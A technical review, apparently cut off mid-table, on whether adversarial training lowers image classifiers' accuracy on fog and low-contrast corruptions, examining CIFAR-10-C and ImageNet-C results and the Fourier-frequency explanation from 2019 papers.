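# Does adversarial training still hurt large vision models on fog and low contrast?

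## Background on corruption benchmarks, adversarial training and image frequencies

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A good classifier rarely errs on photographs like those it learned from, but it can err more often on altered ones. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has changed very slightly, in whatever way most damages a particular model's prediction. A common corruption is an ordinary degradation that involves no attacker, such as sensor noise, blur, fog or a loss of contrast.

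Adversarial training, the standard defence against adversarial examples, means training the network on them. In 2019 researchers found that it also affected accuracy on common corruptions, raising it on noisy images and lowering it on foggy and low-contrast ones. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) traced this difference to spatial frequency, roughly the fineness of the detail in an image. Whether the same holds for today's much larger models depends on how the training works, how the test images are made and what counts as a loss of accuracy.

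Most of the evidence comes from two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of colour images, 32 pixels on a side. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of full-size photographs, which networks commonly process at 224 pixels on a side.

### Adversarial training and its budget

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses. Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss L small, where the loss measures how wrong the network is on an image x with correct label y. Adversarial training puts an opponent inside the average:

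$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the pixel change δ, no larger than ε, that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under this worst change. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of the change, and the Lp norm defines how that size is measured. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value, so every colour value of every pixel may move by up to ε. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many.

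Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent. The attack starts at a random point within the budget. It then repeatedly moves each pixel value a small step in the direction that increases the loss and clips the pixel's total change to the budget. The network then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed image. For CIFAR-10, they used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

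Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The paper's wide network reached 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained version reached 45.8% against a 20-step attack. The drop of about eight points on clean images complicates every comparison on fog and contrast, because a lower score there may partly reflect lower accuracy overall.

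The budgets have since become conventional. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a standardised benchmark of resistance to attack, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity norm, 0.5 for CIFAR-10 under the L2 norm, and 4/255 for ImageNet under the L-infinity norm. The budgets are meant to be small enough that no change within them alters an image's true label. A budget of 4/255 is about 1.6% of the range from black to white, and most people would not notice a change of that size.

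### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

Corruption benchmarks ask for average performance where adversarial benchmarks ask for the worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard ones by running algorithms over existing test images. ImageNet-C has 15 corruption types:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
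- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption type comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the test set. CIFAR-10-C applies the same scheme to the small CIFAR-10 images, with 10,000 test images per severity for each type (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*). Four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) are provided for tuning a method without using the main test corruptions. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) count all 19 as part of CIFAR-10-C in their survey, *Larger is not Better*, so two papers that report a "CIFAR-10-C average" may have averaged over different sets of corruptions.

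Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions, because testing a model on fog after training it on fog gives little evidence of how well it would handle an unfamiliar corruption.

Their summary score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Let $E_{s,k}$ be a model's error rate on corruption k at severity s, and $E^{\text{base}}_{s,k}$ that of a fixed baseline model. With K corruption types,

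$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,k}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{base}}_{s,k}}$$

usually multiplied by 100. The division stops intrinsically hard corruptions from dominating the average. On ImageNet-C the baseline is AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and lower is better. A ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network of moderate size, scores an mCE of 76.7, with 66 on fog and 71 on contrast. It makes about two thirds as many errors in fog as AlexNet does.

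Mean accuracy and mCE can rank the same two models differently. Yin and colleagues used an ordinarily trained network as their CIFAR-10-C baseline, so its mCE is 100 by definition. Their adversarially trained network had higher mean accuracy over the corruptions, 81.0% against 77.3%, but a worse mCE of 108. Brightness accounts for much of the discrepancy. The ordinary network misclassifies 5.1% of brightened images and the adversarially trained one 13.0%. That gap is modest in percentage points, but mCE uses the ratio of the two error rates, which is 2.6. RobustBench ranks models by mean accuracy, so its ranking may differ from one based on mCE. Neither average can answer a question about fog and contrast, which requires the accuracies for those two corruptions.

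### How the fog and contrast images are made

The contrast corruption pulls every pixel towards the average colour of its own image:

$$x' = m + c\,(x - m)$$

Here x is the original pixel value, m is the image mean for each colour channel, and c is a factor below 1. Setting c = 1 would leave the image unchanged, and c = 0 would turn it into a single flat colour.

Fog takes two steps. The code first generates a smooth random pattern p, with values between 0 and 1, by the diamond-square algorithm. This sets values at widely spaced grid points, fills in the midpoints with the average of their neighbours plus a random displacement, then halves the spacing and repeats with smaller displacements. The large shapes in the pattern are therefore strong and the small ones weak, as in a cloud. The code then adds the pattern to the image, identically in all three colour channels, and rescales:

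$$x' = (x + a\,p)\,\frac{M}{M + a}$$

where M is the brightest value in the original image and a is the strength of the fog. The settings below come from YAMLE, a Python library that carries a copy of the benchmark's released code adapted to variable image sizes.

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast factor c, CIFAR-10-C | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Contrast factor c, ImageNet-C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
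| Fog strength a, CIFAR-10-C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Fog strength a, ImageNet-C | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

For fog and contrast, the same severity number denotes a much stronger corruption on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C. The mildest ImageNet-C contrast setting equals the third CIFAR-10-C setting, and the mildest ImageNet-C fog is as strong as the heaviest CIFAR-10-C fog. An accuracy loss measured on CIFAR-10-C may therefore poorly predict the loss on ImageNet-C, even without any difference between the models.

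Fog also reduces contrast. In an image whose brightest value is 1, the rescaling multiplies the original picture by 1/(1 + a), which leaves a quarter of its contrast beneath the added fog at the top ImageNet severity. The contrast corruption at its top severity leaves a twentieth, shrinking the full range of 256 brightness levels to about 13. Because the benchmark stores its images as JPEG files, rounding and compression permanently destroy some of the faint detail.

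These changes are much larger than a perturbation budget. At c = 0.05, a pixel that starts half the brightness range away from the mean moves by 0.475, roughly thirty times the 4/255 that the ImageNet adversary may use. The min-max formula therefore doesn't tell us whether adversarial training helps or hurts on fog and contrast, so the effect has to be measured by experiment.

### Spatial frequency

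The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns. Each pattern is a regular alternation of light and dark that runs across the picture in some direction with some number of cycles. For one colour channel of an image with N pixels on a side, the two-dimensional discrete transform is

$$F[u,v] = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} x[j,k]\; e^{-2\pi i\,(uj+vk)/N}$$

The pair (u, v) gives the number of cycles down and across the image. F[u,v] is a complex number whose magnitude is the strength of that stripe pattern and whose angle sets where the light bands fall. The squared magnitude is the energy at that frequency. Adding all the patterns together, each at its own strength and position, reproduces the original image exactly.

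Low frequencies have few cycles across the image, and frequency zero is the image mean. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, low frequencies carry the bright sky, the darker grass and the dog as a soft-edged blob. High frequencies have many cycles, up to the point where neighbouring pixels alternate between light and dark (16 cycles across a CIFAR-10 image). They carry fur, blades of grass, the sharpness of outlines and sensor noise. Squinting at the picture removes most of them.

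Photographs hold most of their energy at low frequencies, as Yin and colleagues confirmed by averaging the spectra of the CIFAR-10 validation images. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface and have similar values, so most of the variation happens over long distances. Even a sharp edge has most of its energy at low frequencies. In a picture whose left half is black and right half white, a wave of one cycle across the width holds about 81% of the energy apart from the mean, a wave of three cycles holds 9%, and finer waves share the rest.

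Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel has its energy spread evenly over all frequencies. It is "high-frequency" only relative to photographs, which have a smaller share of their energy at high frequencies. Yin and colleagues use "high" and "low" in this relative sense throughout.

By the same standard, contrast loss counts as a low-frequency corruption. The change it makes to an image, x' − x, equals (c − 1)(x − m), which is a scaled negative of the photograph with its mean removed, so its energy is concentrated at the same frequencies as the photograph's. "Low-frequency" describes where most of the change lies, but the contrast formula multiplies every frequency except zero by the same factor c, so it weakens fine detail such as the fur as much as coarse shapes such as the blob. Fog adds a pattern that is coarse by construction and also scales down the whole photograph's pixel values.

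These experiments often include a much simpler procedure alongside adversarial training, called Gaussian noise augmentation. It adds an independent random number from a bell curve to every pixel value of the training images. Unlike adversarial changes, this noise does not depend on the model. In the version that Yin and colleagues used, the standard deviation varies at random between training steps, from zero to a maximum of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 or 0.4 on ImageNet, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The benchmark's own Gaussian noise has standard deviations from 0.04 to 0.10 on CIFAR-10-C and from 0.08 to 0.38 on ImageNet-C, so the network trains on almost the same noise it is tested on. The RobustBench leaderboard warns of this overlap beside one such entry. A gain on noise is therefore unsurprising after Gaussian augmentation but more informative after adversarial training, which uses small,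 targeted changes rather than large random ones.

### Three measures of the penalty, and the matched comparison

Suppose a network with ordinary training has accuracy $S_0$ on clean images and $S_k$ on corruption $k$, and the same network with adversarial training has accuracies $T_0$ and $T_k$. There are three reasonable ways to measure how much adversarial training hurt performance.

- The raw penalty is the plain difference in accuracy, $S_k - T_k$.
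- The excess penalty subtracts the loss on clean images: $(S_k - T_k) - (S_0 - T_0)$.
- The share of clean accuracy retained compares $S_k/S_0$ with $T_k/T_0$.

In the CIFAR-10 networks of Yin and colleagues, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 9.01 points, from 96.26% to 87.25%. The corruption figures are averages over the five severities.

| | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary training | 89.97% | 82.25% |
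| Accuracy, adversarial training | 72.63% | 77.00% |
| Raw penalty (points) | 17.34 | 5.25 |
| Excess penalty (points) | 8.33 | −3.76 |
| Share retained, ordinary training | 93.5% | 85.4% |
| Share retained, adversarial training | 83.2% | 88.3% |

The adversarially trained network does worse on fog by every measure. On contrast its accuracy is lower than the ordinary network's, but it has a smaller drop from its own clean accuracy. The raw penalty is the relevant measure for choosing a camera system for bad weather, because only final accuracy matters for that choice. The other two measures are a fairer test of the frequency explanation, because a network that has become worse at everything will also be worse on fog, even if frequencies play no part.

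The excess penalty and the share of accuracy retained can also lead to opposite conclusions, mostly when accuracy is low. ImageNet-C contrast is hard enough for this to matter. If clean accuracy fell from 80% to 70% and accuracy on severe contrast fell from 40% to 32% (invented figures), the excess penalty would be −2 points, which looks like a gain, but the share retained would drop from 50% to 46%.

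Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, make the general case for controlling for clean accuracy, which they call a confounder. They fit a curve through many standard models to predict accuracy on altered data from clean accuracy, and credit a method only with accuracy above the curve. This approach is more careful than the excess penalty, which assumes that each point of accuracy lost on clean images lowers accuracy on corrupted images by exactly one point. But fitting the curve requires dozens of evaluated models, and most papers on adversarial training report a handful. Taori and colleagues also measure the difference in accuracy on altered data between a model with an intervention and the same model without it, which is the raw penalty with the sign reversed.

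These figures are meaningful only if S and T come from the same network, because other factors also affect robustness to corruption. In the ImageNet-C results of Hendrycks and Dietterich, replacing the older VGG-11 network with a ResNet-50 cuts the fog error score from 84 to 66 without adversarial training. Adding artistically restyled images to the training data lowers a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 69.3. Extra training data also helps, and Croce and colleagues flag the leaderboard entries that use it. Leaderboard comparisons mix these effects. On CIFAR-10-C, RobustBench lists a very large network with L2 adversarial training at 84.90% and a far smaller one trained with Gaussian noise at 85.04%, but we can't determine what either kind of training contributed from those two entries alone.

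A matched comparison removes the ambiguity by holding architecture, training data and augmentation fixed and adding adversarial training to only one of the two models. Their clean accuracy will still differ because adversarial training lowers it, so even a well-matched pair needs the excess penalty or the retained share reported beside the raw figure.

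## Adversarial training is found to lower accuracy on fog and contrast (2019)

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples and errors on noisy images have the same source, so training against one should help with the other. On CIFAR-10-C, they found that adversarial training improved accuracy on noise and several kinds of blur but made it much worse on fog and contrast.

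### Why adversarial training should help with noise

The argument is geometric. A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The images that a classifier gets wrong form a region of that space, the error region. Random noise moves the point in a random direction, and the error rate on noisy images is the fraction of these moves that end in the error region. An attacker looks for the shortest move that ends there.

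For a linear classifier the error region has a flat edge, and the error rate in noise fixes the length of that shortest move. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ, the nearest error lies at a distance

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. With noise of 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away, while a typical noisy image is 5.54 away, because small changes to 3,072 values add up. So a classifier that is right on 99% of noisy images can still have an error more than 20 times closer than the noise itself. By the same formula, pushing the nearest error out to 0.5, the usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10, would require an error rate in that noise of about three in ten million.

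Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues checked how far they depart from the formula. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the linear prediction. Adversarial training increased both the noise level the network could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error.

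Ford and colleagues also used a theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, that holds for any classifier. If the error rate in noise, μ, is below one half, then at least half of all noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Moving errors beyond this distance from typical noisy images therefore requires a lower error rate in noise. The theorem concerns distances from noisy images, however, while adversarial training aims to move errors away from clean ones. The link between the two is an observed pattern, and they found an exception. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, an adversarially trained network scored 78.2% in strong Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. Earlier work had found that the adversarially trained network resists small changes by thresholding its input, which makes it far from linear.

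The formula and the theorem both assume Gaussian noise, which shifts an image equally in all directions, whereas fog shifts it a long way in a few directions. Neither result covers fog or contrast, so the hope that resistance to attack would carry over to corruptions in general was an extrapolation.

### The three kinds of training and the exception

Ford and colleagues compared ordinary training, adversarial training and Gaussian noise augmentation on CIFAR-10-C. For adversarial training, they used the network that Mądry and colleagues had released. For noise augmentation, they trained their own networks, using noise with a maximum standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.4.

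Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training raised average accuracy across all corruptions from 76.3% to 80.9%. Accuracy rose from 59.3% to 82.8% on shot noise and from 51.1% to 80.2% on glass blur, but fell from 90.4% to 72.7% on fog and from 92.2% to 77.0% on contrast. On the most severe contrast corruption, the ordinary network scored 85.7% and the adversarially trained one 55.3%.

Gaussian augmentation lowered accuracy even more. The network trained with the weaker noise averaged 58.9% on contrast and scored 19.4% at the highest severity, compared with 10% for random guessing. With the stronger noise, the contrast average dropped to 41.5%. Gaussian augmentation uses no adversarial examples, so the drop can't be specific to adversarial training. Yin and colleagues later attributed it to a greater reliance on low frequencies, which both kinds of training encourage.

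Ford and colleagues also cite an earlier result in favour of adversarial training, which Hendrycks and Dietterich obtained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a ResNet-50 fine-tuned with adversarial logit pairing, a relative of adversarial training. This method, introduced in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), adds a term to the loss that pulls together the network's raw class scores for a clean image and its adversarial version. In their published paper, they report that when the network was shown short sequences of slightly changing images, its prediction flipped from one frame to the next 41% less often. This measures how stable the predictions are, not how accurate they are on corrupted images, and a stable prediction can still be wrong. The ten kinds of change in the main test also include neither fog nor contrast, so the result doesn't conflict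 with the later finding.

### The penalty under three measures

Yin and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10-C a few months later. Their figures agree with those of Ford and colleagues on fog but not on contrast. The table compares the two papers, with accuracies in per cent and penalties in percentage points, where a negative penalty is a gain. Ford and colleagues give the clean accuracy of their ordinary network only as 95%, so the last two columns are approximate for their rows.

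| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Raw penalty | Excess penalty | Share of clean accuracy retained, ordinary / adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Yin and colleagues** | | | | | |
| Clean | 96.3 | 87.3 | 9.0 | | |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | −15.0 | −24.0 | 70% / 95% |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 17.3 | 8.3 | 93% / 83% |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 5.3 | −3.8 | 85% / 88% |
| **Ford and colleagues** | | | | | |
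| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | −23.5 | −31 | 62% / 95% |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 17.7 | 10 | 95% / 83% |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 15.2 | 7 | 97% / 88% |

Adversarial training clearly helps on noise and hurts on fog under every measure in both papers. Of the 15 corruptions in Yin and colleagues' table, fog is the only one on which adversarial training lowered accuracy by more than it did on clean images. Brightness comes closest, with a loss of 7.9 points compared with 9.0 on clean images.

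The result for contrast depends on which ordinary network is the baseline. Adversarial training has an excess penalty of about seven points relative to the network in Ford and colleagues, but a negative excess relative to the one in Yin and colleagues. A reader who saw only the numbers from Yin and colleagues would conclude that fog is a special problem and that the loss on contrast is part of a general loss of accuracy.

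### Contrast by severity, and why the two papers differ

An average over five severities can hide a loss of accuracy that appears only in the most severely corrupted images. Ford and colleagues give the accuracy at each severity in an appendix (in per cent, with severities renumbered here from 1 to 5).

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast, ordinary | 94.73 | 94.22 | 93.67 | 92.51 | 85.66 |
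| Contrast, adversarial | 86.65 | 84.59 | 82.09 | 76.40 | 55.29 |
| Raw penalty | 8.08 | 9.63 | 11.58 | 16.11 | 30.37 |
| Fog, ordinary | 94.90 | 94.75 | 93.98 | 91.69 | 76.58 |
| Fog, adversarial | 86.75 | 84.65 | 79.16 | 68.41 | 44.17 |
| Raw penalty | 8.15 | 10.10 | 14.82 | 23.28 | 32.41 |

In this pair, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by about eight points. At severity 1, the losses on fog and contrast are the same size as the clean loss, so there is no excess penalty. The excess then grows with each severity level. On contrast, it is about two points at severity 2, four at 3, eight at 4 and 22 at 5, so the most severe images account for roughly 60% of the total. On fog, the excess grows earlier and reaches about 15 points by severity 4.

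The drop from 85.7% to 55.3%, which both papers quote in their main text, is therefore the extreme case. It is also a comparison with one particular ordinary network, and the two papers differ on this comparison.

The two papers' adversarial results agree to within 0.1 point on all 15 corruptions, so they almost certainly come from the same network, the one that Mądry and colleagues released, tested on the same images. The disagreement must therefore come from the ordinary networks, not the test data. Those networks differ by 0.4 points on fog but by 9.9 on contrast, the largest gap on any corruption. Neither paper explains the contrast gap. If the ordinary network in Yin and colleagues had matched the other one at severities 1 to 4, its 82.3% average on contrast would imply a score of about 36% at severity 5, well below the adversarially trained network's 55%.

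This also means that the comparisons may not be well matched. Yin and colleagues probably compared their own ordinary network with an adversarially trained one they had downloaded. Ford and colleagues say in the text that their ordinary network was also released by Mądry and colleagues, but in the appendix they label it with the architecture they used for their own training runs. Neither paper reports how much the contrast score varies when the same network is retrained from a different random start, and a gap of ten points between two ordinary networks suggests it may vary a lot.

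The fog result doesn't have this weakness, because Yin and colleagues give their ordinary network's accuracy on fog at each severity, from 96.1% down to 74.3%. Subtracting the adversarial figures above from these gives raw penalties of 9, 10, 15, 22 and 30 points, nearly the same as those in the table.

A later CIFAR-10 study supports the direction of both effects. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) compared adversarial training with Gaussian augmentation and gradient regularisation, which penalises a network for being sensitive to small input changes. Adversarial training improved accuracy on each broad type of corruption, but every method did worse than ordinary training on fog and contrast individually.

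### What the 2019 papers tested on ImageNet

Neither paper tested an adversarially trained network on ImageNet. Ford and colleagues explain that no robust ImageNet model was publicly available. Yin and colleagues write that similar results had been reported on ImageNet-C, but those results come from Gaussian augmentation.

Their ImageNet table has the same limit. It compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained on Gaussian noise. Noise augmentation lowered accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 47.4% and on contrast from 44.5% to 35.8%, while clean accuracy fell only from 76.2% to 74.3%. The drop in accuracy was therefore about eight points larger on fog than on clean images, and about seven points larger on contrast. On Gaussian noise, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 69.6%.

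Even this penalty depends on how the test images are stored. Yin and colleagues corrupted the images in memory and gave them directly to the network, whereas the public ImageNet-C files are compressed as JPEGs. Ford and colleagues tested both versions with a different network, Inception v3. On the images corrupted in memory, Gaussian augmentation lowered accuracy from 60.0% to 54.0% on fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on contrast. On the public files the difference almost disappeared, with averages of 52.4% and 52.3% on fog and 35.9% and 35.8% on contrast. The noise-trained network was slightly better at mild severities and slightly worse at high ones. Compression offset the penalty because it hurt the ordinary network much more, presumably because training on noise also gives some protection against compression artefacts. CIFAR-10-C avoids this problem because its files are uncompressed.

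Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) reported in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an early version of their benchmark paper, that results on 32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones, so the CIFAR-10 findings might not carry over. Gaussian augmentation is also not a substitute for adversarial training. In the CIFAR-10 figures of Yin and colleagues, it lowered accuracy on contrast by 25 points, while adversarial training lowered it by five.

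## The Fourier explanation and its experiments (2019)

Yin and colleagues used spatial frequency to explain why adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation have similar effects on accuracy under noise and fog. They trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. Accuracy was above 30% with only the lowest frequencies left, when the images looked like blobs of colour. It was above 50% with only high frequencies left, when the images looked almost blank to a person. Coarse and fine structure therefore each carry enough information for classification, and ordinary training gives networks no incentive to use whichever kind survives bad weather.

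To measure which frequencies each corruption changes at severity 3, Yin and colleagues subtracted the clean image from the corrupted one, took the Fourier transform of the difference and averaged its magnitude over the CIFAR-10 validation images. Relative to the frequency content of photographs, noise and many kinds of blur mostly change the high frequencies, while fog and contrast loss mostly change the low ones.

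The Fourier account connects these two observations through training. Noise and adversarial changes make fine detail unreliable, so a network trained on them should depend more on coarse structure. It should then do better on corruptions that mainly disturb fine detail and worse on those that mainly disturb coarse structure. The corruption spectra are simple to measure, so the open questions are whether this training shifts a network towards low frequencies and whether that shift causes the lower accuracy on fog and contrast.

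### Fourier heat maps

To see which frequencies a network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues add one stripe pattern at a time to the test images:

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here X is the image and $U_{i,j}$ is a stripe pattern with frequency (i, j), scaled so that its squared pixel values sum to 1. The number v sets the pattern's strength, and r is randomly +1 or −1. They perturb each colour channel independently and record the network's error rate over many images. Repeating this for every frequency gives the Fourier heat map, a grid of error rates with the lowest frequencies at the centre.

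The CIFAR-10 experiment used 1,000 random test images and stripes with a norm of 4. Spread over 32 × 32 pixels, that norm is a typical change of 0.125 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack that used the full budget of 8/255 on every pixel would have a norm of about 1.0 per channel, so these stripes are about four times larger than any perturbation in adversarial training.

The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation both greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies, but they also shrank the low-error area at the centre of the map, which represents the lowest frequencies. Yin and colleagues call this loss "subtle but distinct". Errors fell across most of the map and rose in only a small part of it, which fits the finding that accuracy improved on many corruptions and fell on few.

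The ImageNet maps cover the 63 × 63 lowest frequencies and used the whole validation set, with a strength of 15.7, or a typical change of 0.07 per pixel. Gaussian augmentation again helped at higher frequencies and hurt at the lowest ones. Neither the maps nor the accuracy tests included an adversarially trained ImageNet network, so the claim that adversarial training shifts a network towards low frequencies was based only on CIFAR-10.

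At a strength of 24, some single stripe patterns pushed ImageNet accuracy below 10%, although a person could still recognise the pictures. Tsuzuku and Sato independently found the same weakness in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018). They identified hundreds of frequency directions that convolutional networks were sensitive to whatever the input image, while changes to individual pixels almost never fooled the networks. Multilayer perceptrons, which have no convolutions, mostly lacked this sensitivity. A heat map therefore reflects both the architecture and the training, so it is risky to apply the CIFAR-10 maps to a different kind of network.

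### Noise confined to a frequency band

A heat map tests one frequency at a time, but real corruptions change many at once. Yin and colleagues therefore also generated Gaussian noise for each colour channel, filtered out part of its spectrum and rescaled the result to a norm of 8. Rescaling made every version of the noise equally large, so only the frequencies differed.

The low-pass filter keeps a square block of frequencies around zero, and the bandwidth is the block's width. At a bandwidth of 3, the noise contains only waves with at most one cycle in each direction, so it looks like large soft patches of light and dark. On this noise, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained and noise-trained networks. Those two did far better than the ordinary network on high-frequency noise.

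This is the clearest evidence in the paper that adversarial training creates a weakness to coarse changes. But the weakness is narrow, since a bandwidth of 3 covers only 9 of the 1,024 frequencies in a CIFAR-10 image. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, objected that Yin and colleagues gave little reason for their choice of noise strengths and did not explore the effect of changing them. A norm of 8 is very strong noise, with a typical change of 0.25 per pixel, and the ordinary network's advantage might be smaller with weaker noise.

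### Filters placed before the network

The heat maps and the filtered noise both measure how training changes which frequencies a network relies on. Yin and colleagues also forced networks to rely on particular frequencies and checked whether the same pattern of gains and losses followed. They put a fixed filter in front of an ordinary network and trained the network with the filter in place. The filter was either low-pass, which removes fine detail from every image, or high-pass, which removes coarse structure.

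| Accuracy (%) | No filter | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| Clean | 96.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 74.5 | 53.7 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 87.7 | 47.4 |
| **ImageNet** | | | |
| Clean | 76.2 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 34.7 | 49.1 |
| Shot noise | 42.9 | 48.9 | 38.4 |
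| Glass blur | 41.9 | 60.0 | 34.6 |

The low-pass filter reproduces the pattern on both datasets, with gains on noise and blur and losses on fog and contrast. These losses exceed the loss on clean images by about 4 points for fog and 9 for contrast on CIFAR-10, and by about 11 for fog and 4 for contrast on ImageNet. The filter involves no noise or adversarial examples, so forcing a model to rely on low frequencies is enough to reduce its accuracy on fog and contrast.

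In Yin and colleagues' ImageNet results, the high-pass filter raised accuracy by 7.4 points on fog and 4.6 points on contrast, and lowered it on the other ten corruptions they tested. This is the opposite of the pattern seen with adversarial training, as the Fourier explanation predicts. The paper's main text says the filter lowered accuracy on every corruption, but that is true only of the CIFAR-10 results.

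Part of that gain may have a simpler explanation. As the paper defines it, the high-pass filter is very mild and removes only the image mean and the waves that run purely vertically or horizontally. Fog brightens the whole picture, and removing the mean directly undoes some of that brightening, whatever the network has learned to rely on.

The low-pass filter's losses also match those of adversarial training poorly in size. Compared with the same ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the filter lowered accuracy by 8 points on fog and 13 on contrast, while adversarial training lowered it by 17 on fog and 5 on contrast. Since adversarial training did far more damage on fog than on contrast, the reverse of the filter's pattern, it must do something beyond filtering out fine detail.

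### High-frequency energy and the change in accuracy

To put all the corruptions on one scale, Yin and colleagues measured how much of each corruption's change lies at high frequencies. If C(X) is the corrupted version of image X and H is a high-pass filter with a bandwidth of 27, the fraction of high-frequency energy is

$$h(C) = \mathbb{E}_{X}\left[\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}\right]$$

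They averaged the score over all validation images and all five severities. On a 32-pixel image, H keeps a wave only if it has at least three cycles both down and across. Noise with equal energy at every frequency would score 27²/32², or about 0.71, and a corruption that changes only broad regions would score close to zero. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, because fine, exactly vertical stripes count as low-frequency.

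They then plotted each corruption's change in accuracy, relative to the ordinary network, against h and fitted a straight line for each kind of training. The line slopes upwards for adversarial training, Gaussian augmentation and the low-pass filter, meaning that gains are bigger on higher-frequency corruptions. It slopes downwards for the high-pass filter.

This test handles lower clean accuracy well, because if adversarial training lowered accuracy by nine points on everything, the whole line would move down and its slope would stay the same. A weakness is that some corruptions leave more room for improvement than others. The ordinary network scores 54% on impulse noise and 95% on brightness, so a large gain was possible only on the noise.

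In the accuracy figures of Yin and colleagues, the ordinary network's accuracy on a corruption has a correlation of −0.91 with the change in accuracy under adversarial training, over the 15 corruptions. Some of this is arithmetic, since the change equals the adversarial network's accuracy minus the ordinary network's. Still, the correlation makes a sloping line on the frequency plot weaker evidence than it looks. Fog is the exception to the pattern. A straight line fitted to the ordinary network's accuracies predicts a loss of about 7 points on fog, but the actual loss was 17. For the contrast corruption, the predicted loss was less than 1 point and the actual loss was 5. Fog therefore needs an explanation other than room for improvement.

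### Training on noise with the spectrum of fog

If frequency were the whole story, training on low-frequency noise should make a network better on low-frequency corruptions. Yin and colleagues tested this with "fog noise", which is random noise shaped to match the average spectrum of fog:

$$\sum_{i,j} z_{i,j}\,U_{i,j}, \qquad z_{i,j} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{i,j}^2)$$

The researchers gave each stripe pattern in the noise a random strength. They set the spread of that strength, $\sigma_{i,j}$, to match the typical strength of the fog corruption at the pattern's frequency. They then trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with this noise added and tested it on the benchmark's fog corruption.

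| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary training | 96.06% | 94.84% | 93.95% | 90.72% | 74.29% |
| Accuracy, trained on fog noise | 90.90% | 87.26% | 81.20% | 71.75% | 46.26% |
| Loss (points) | 5.2 | 7.6 | 12.8 | 19.0 | 28.0 |

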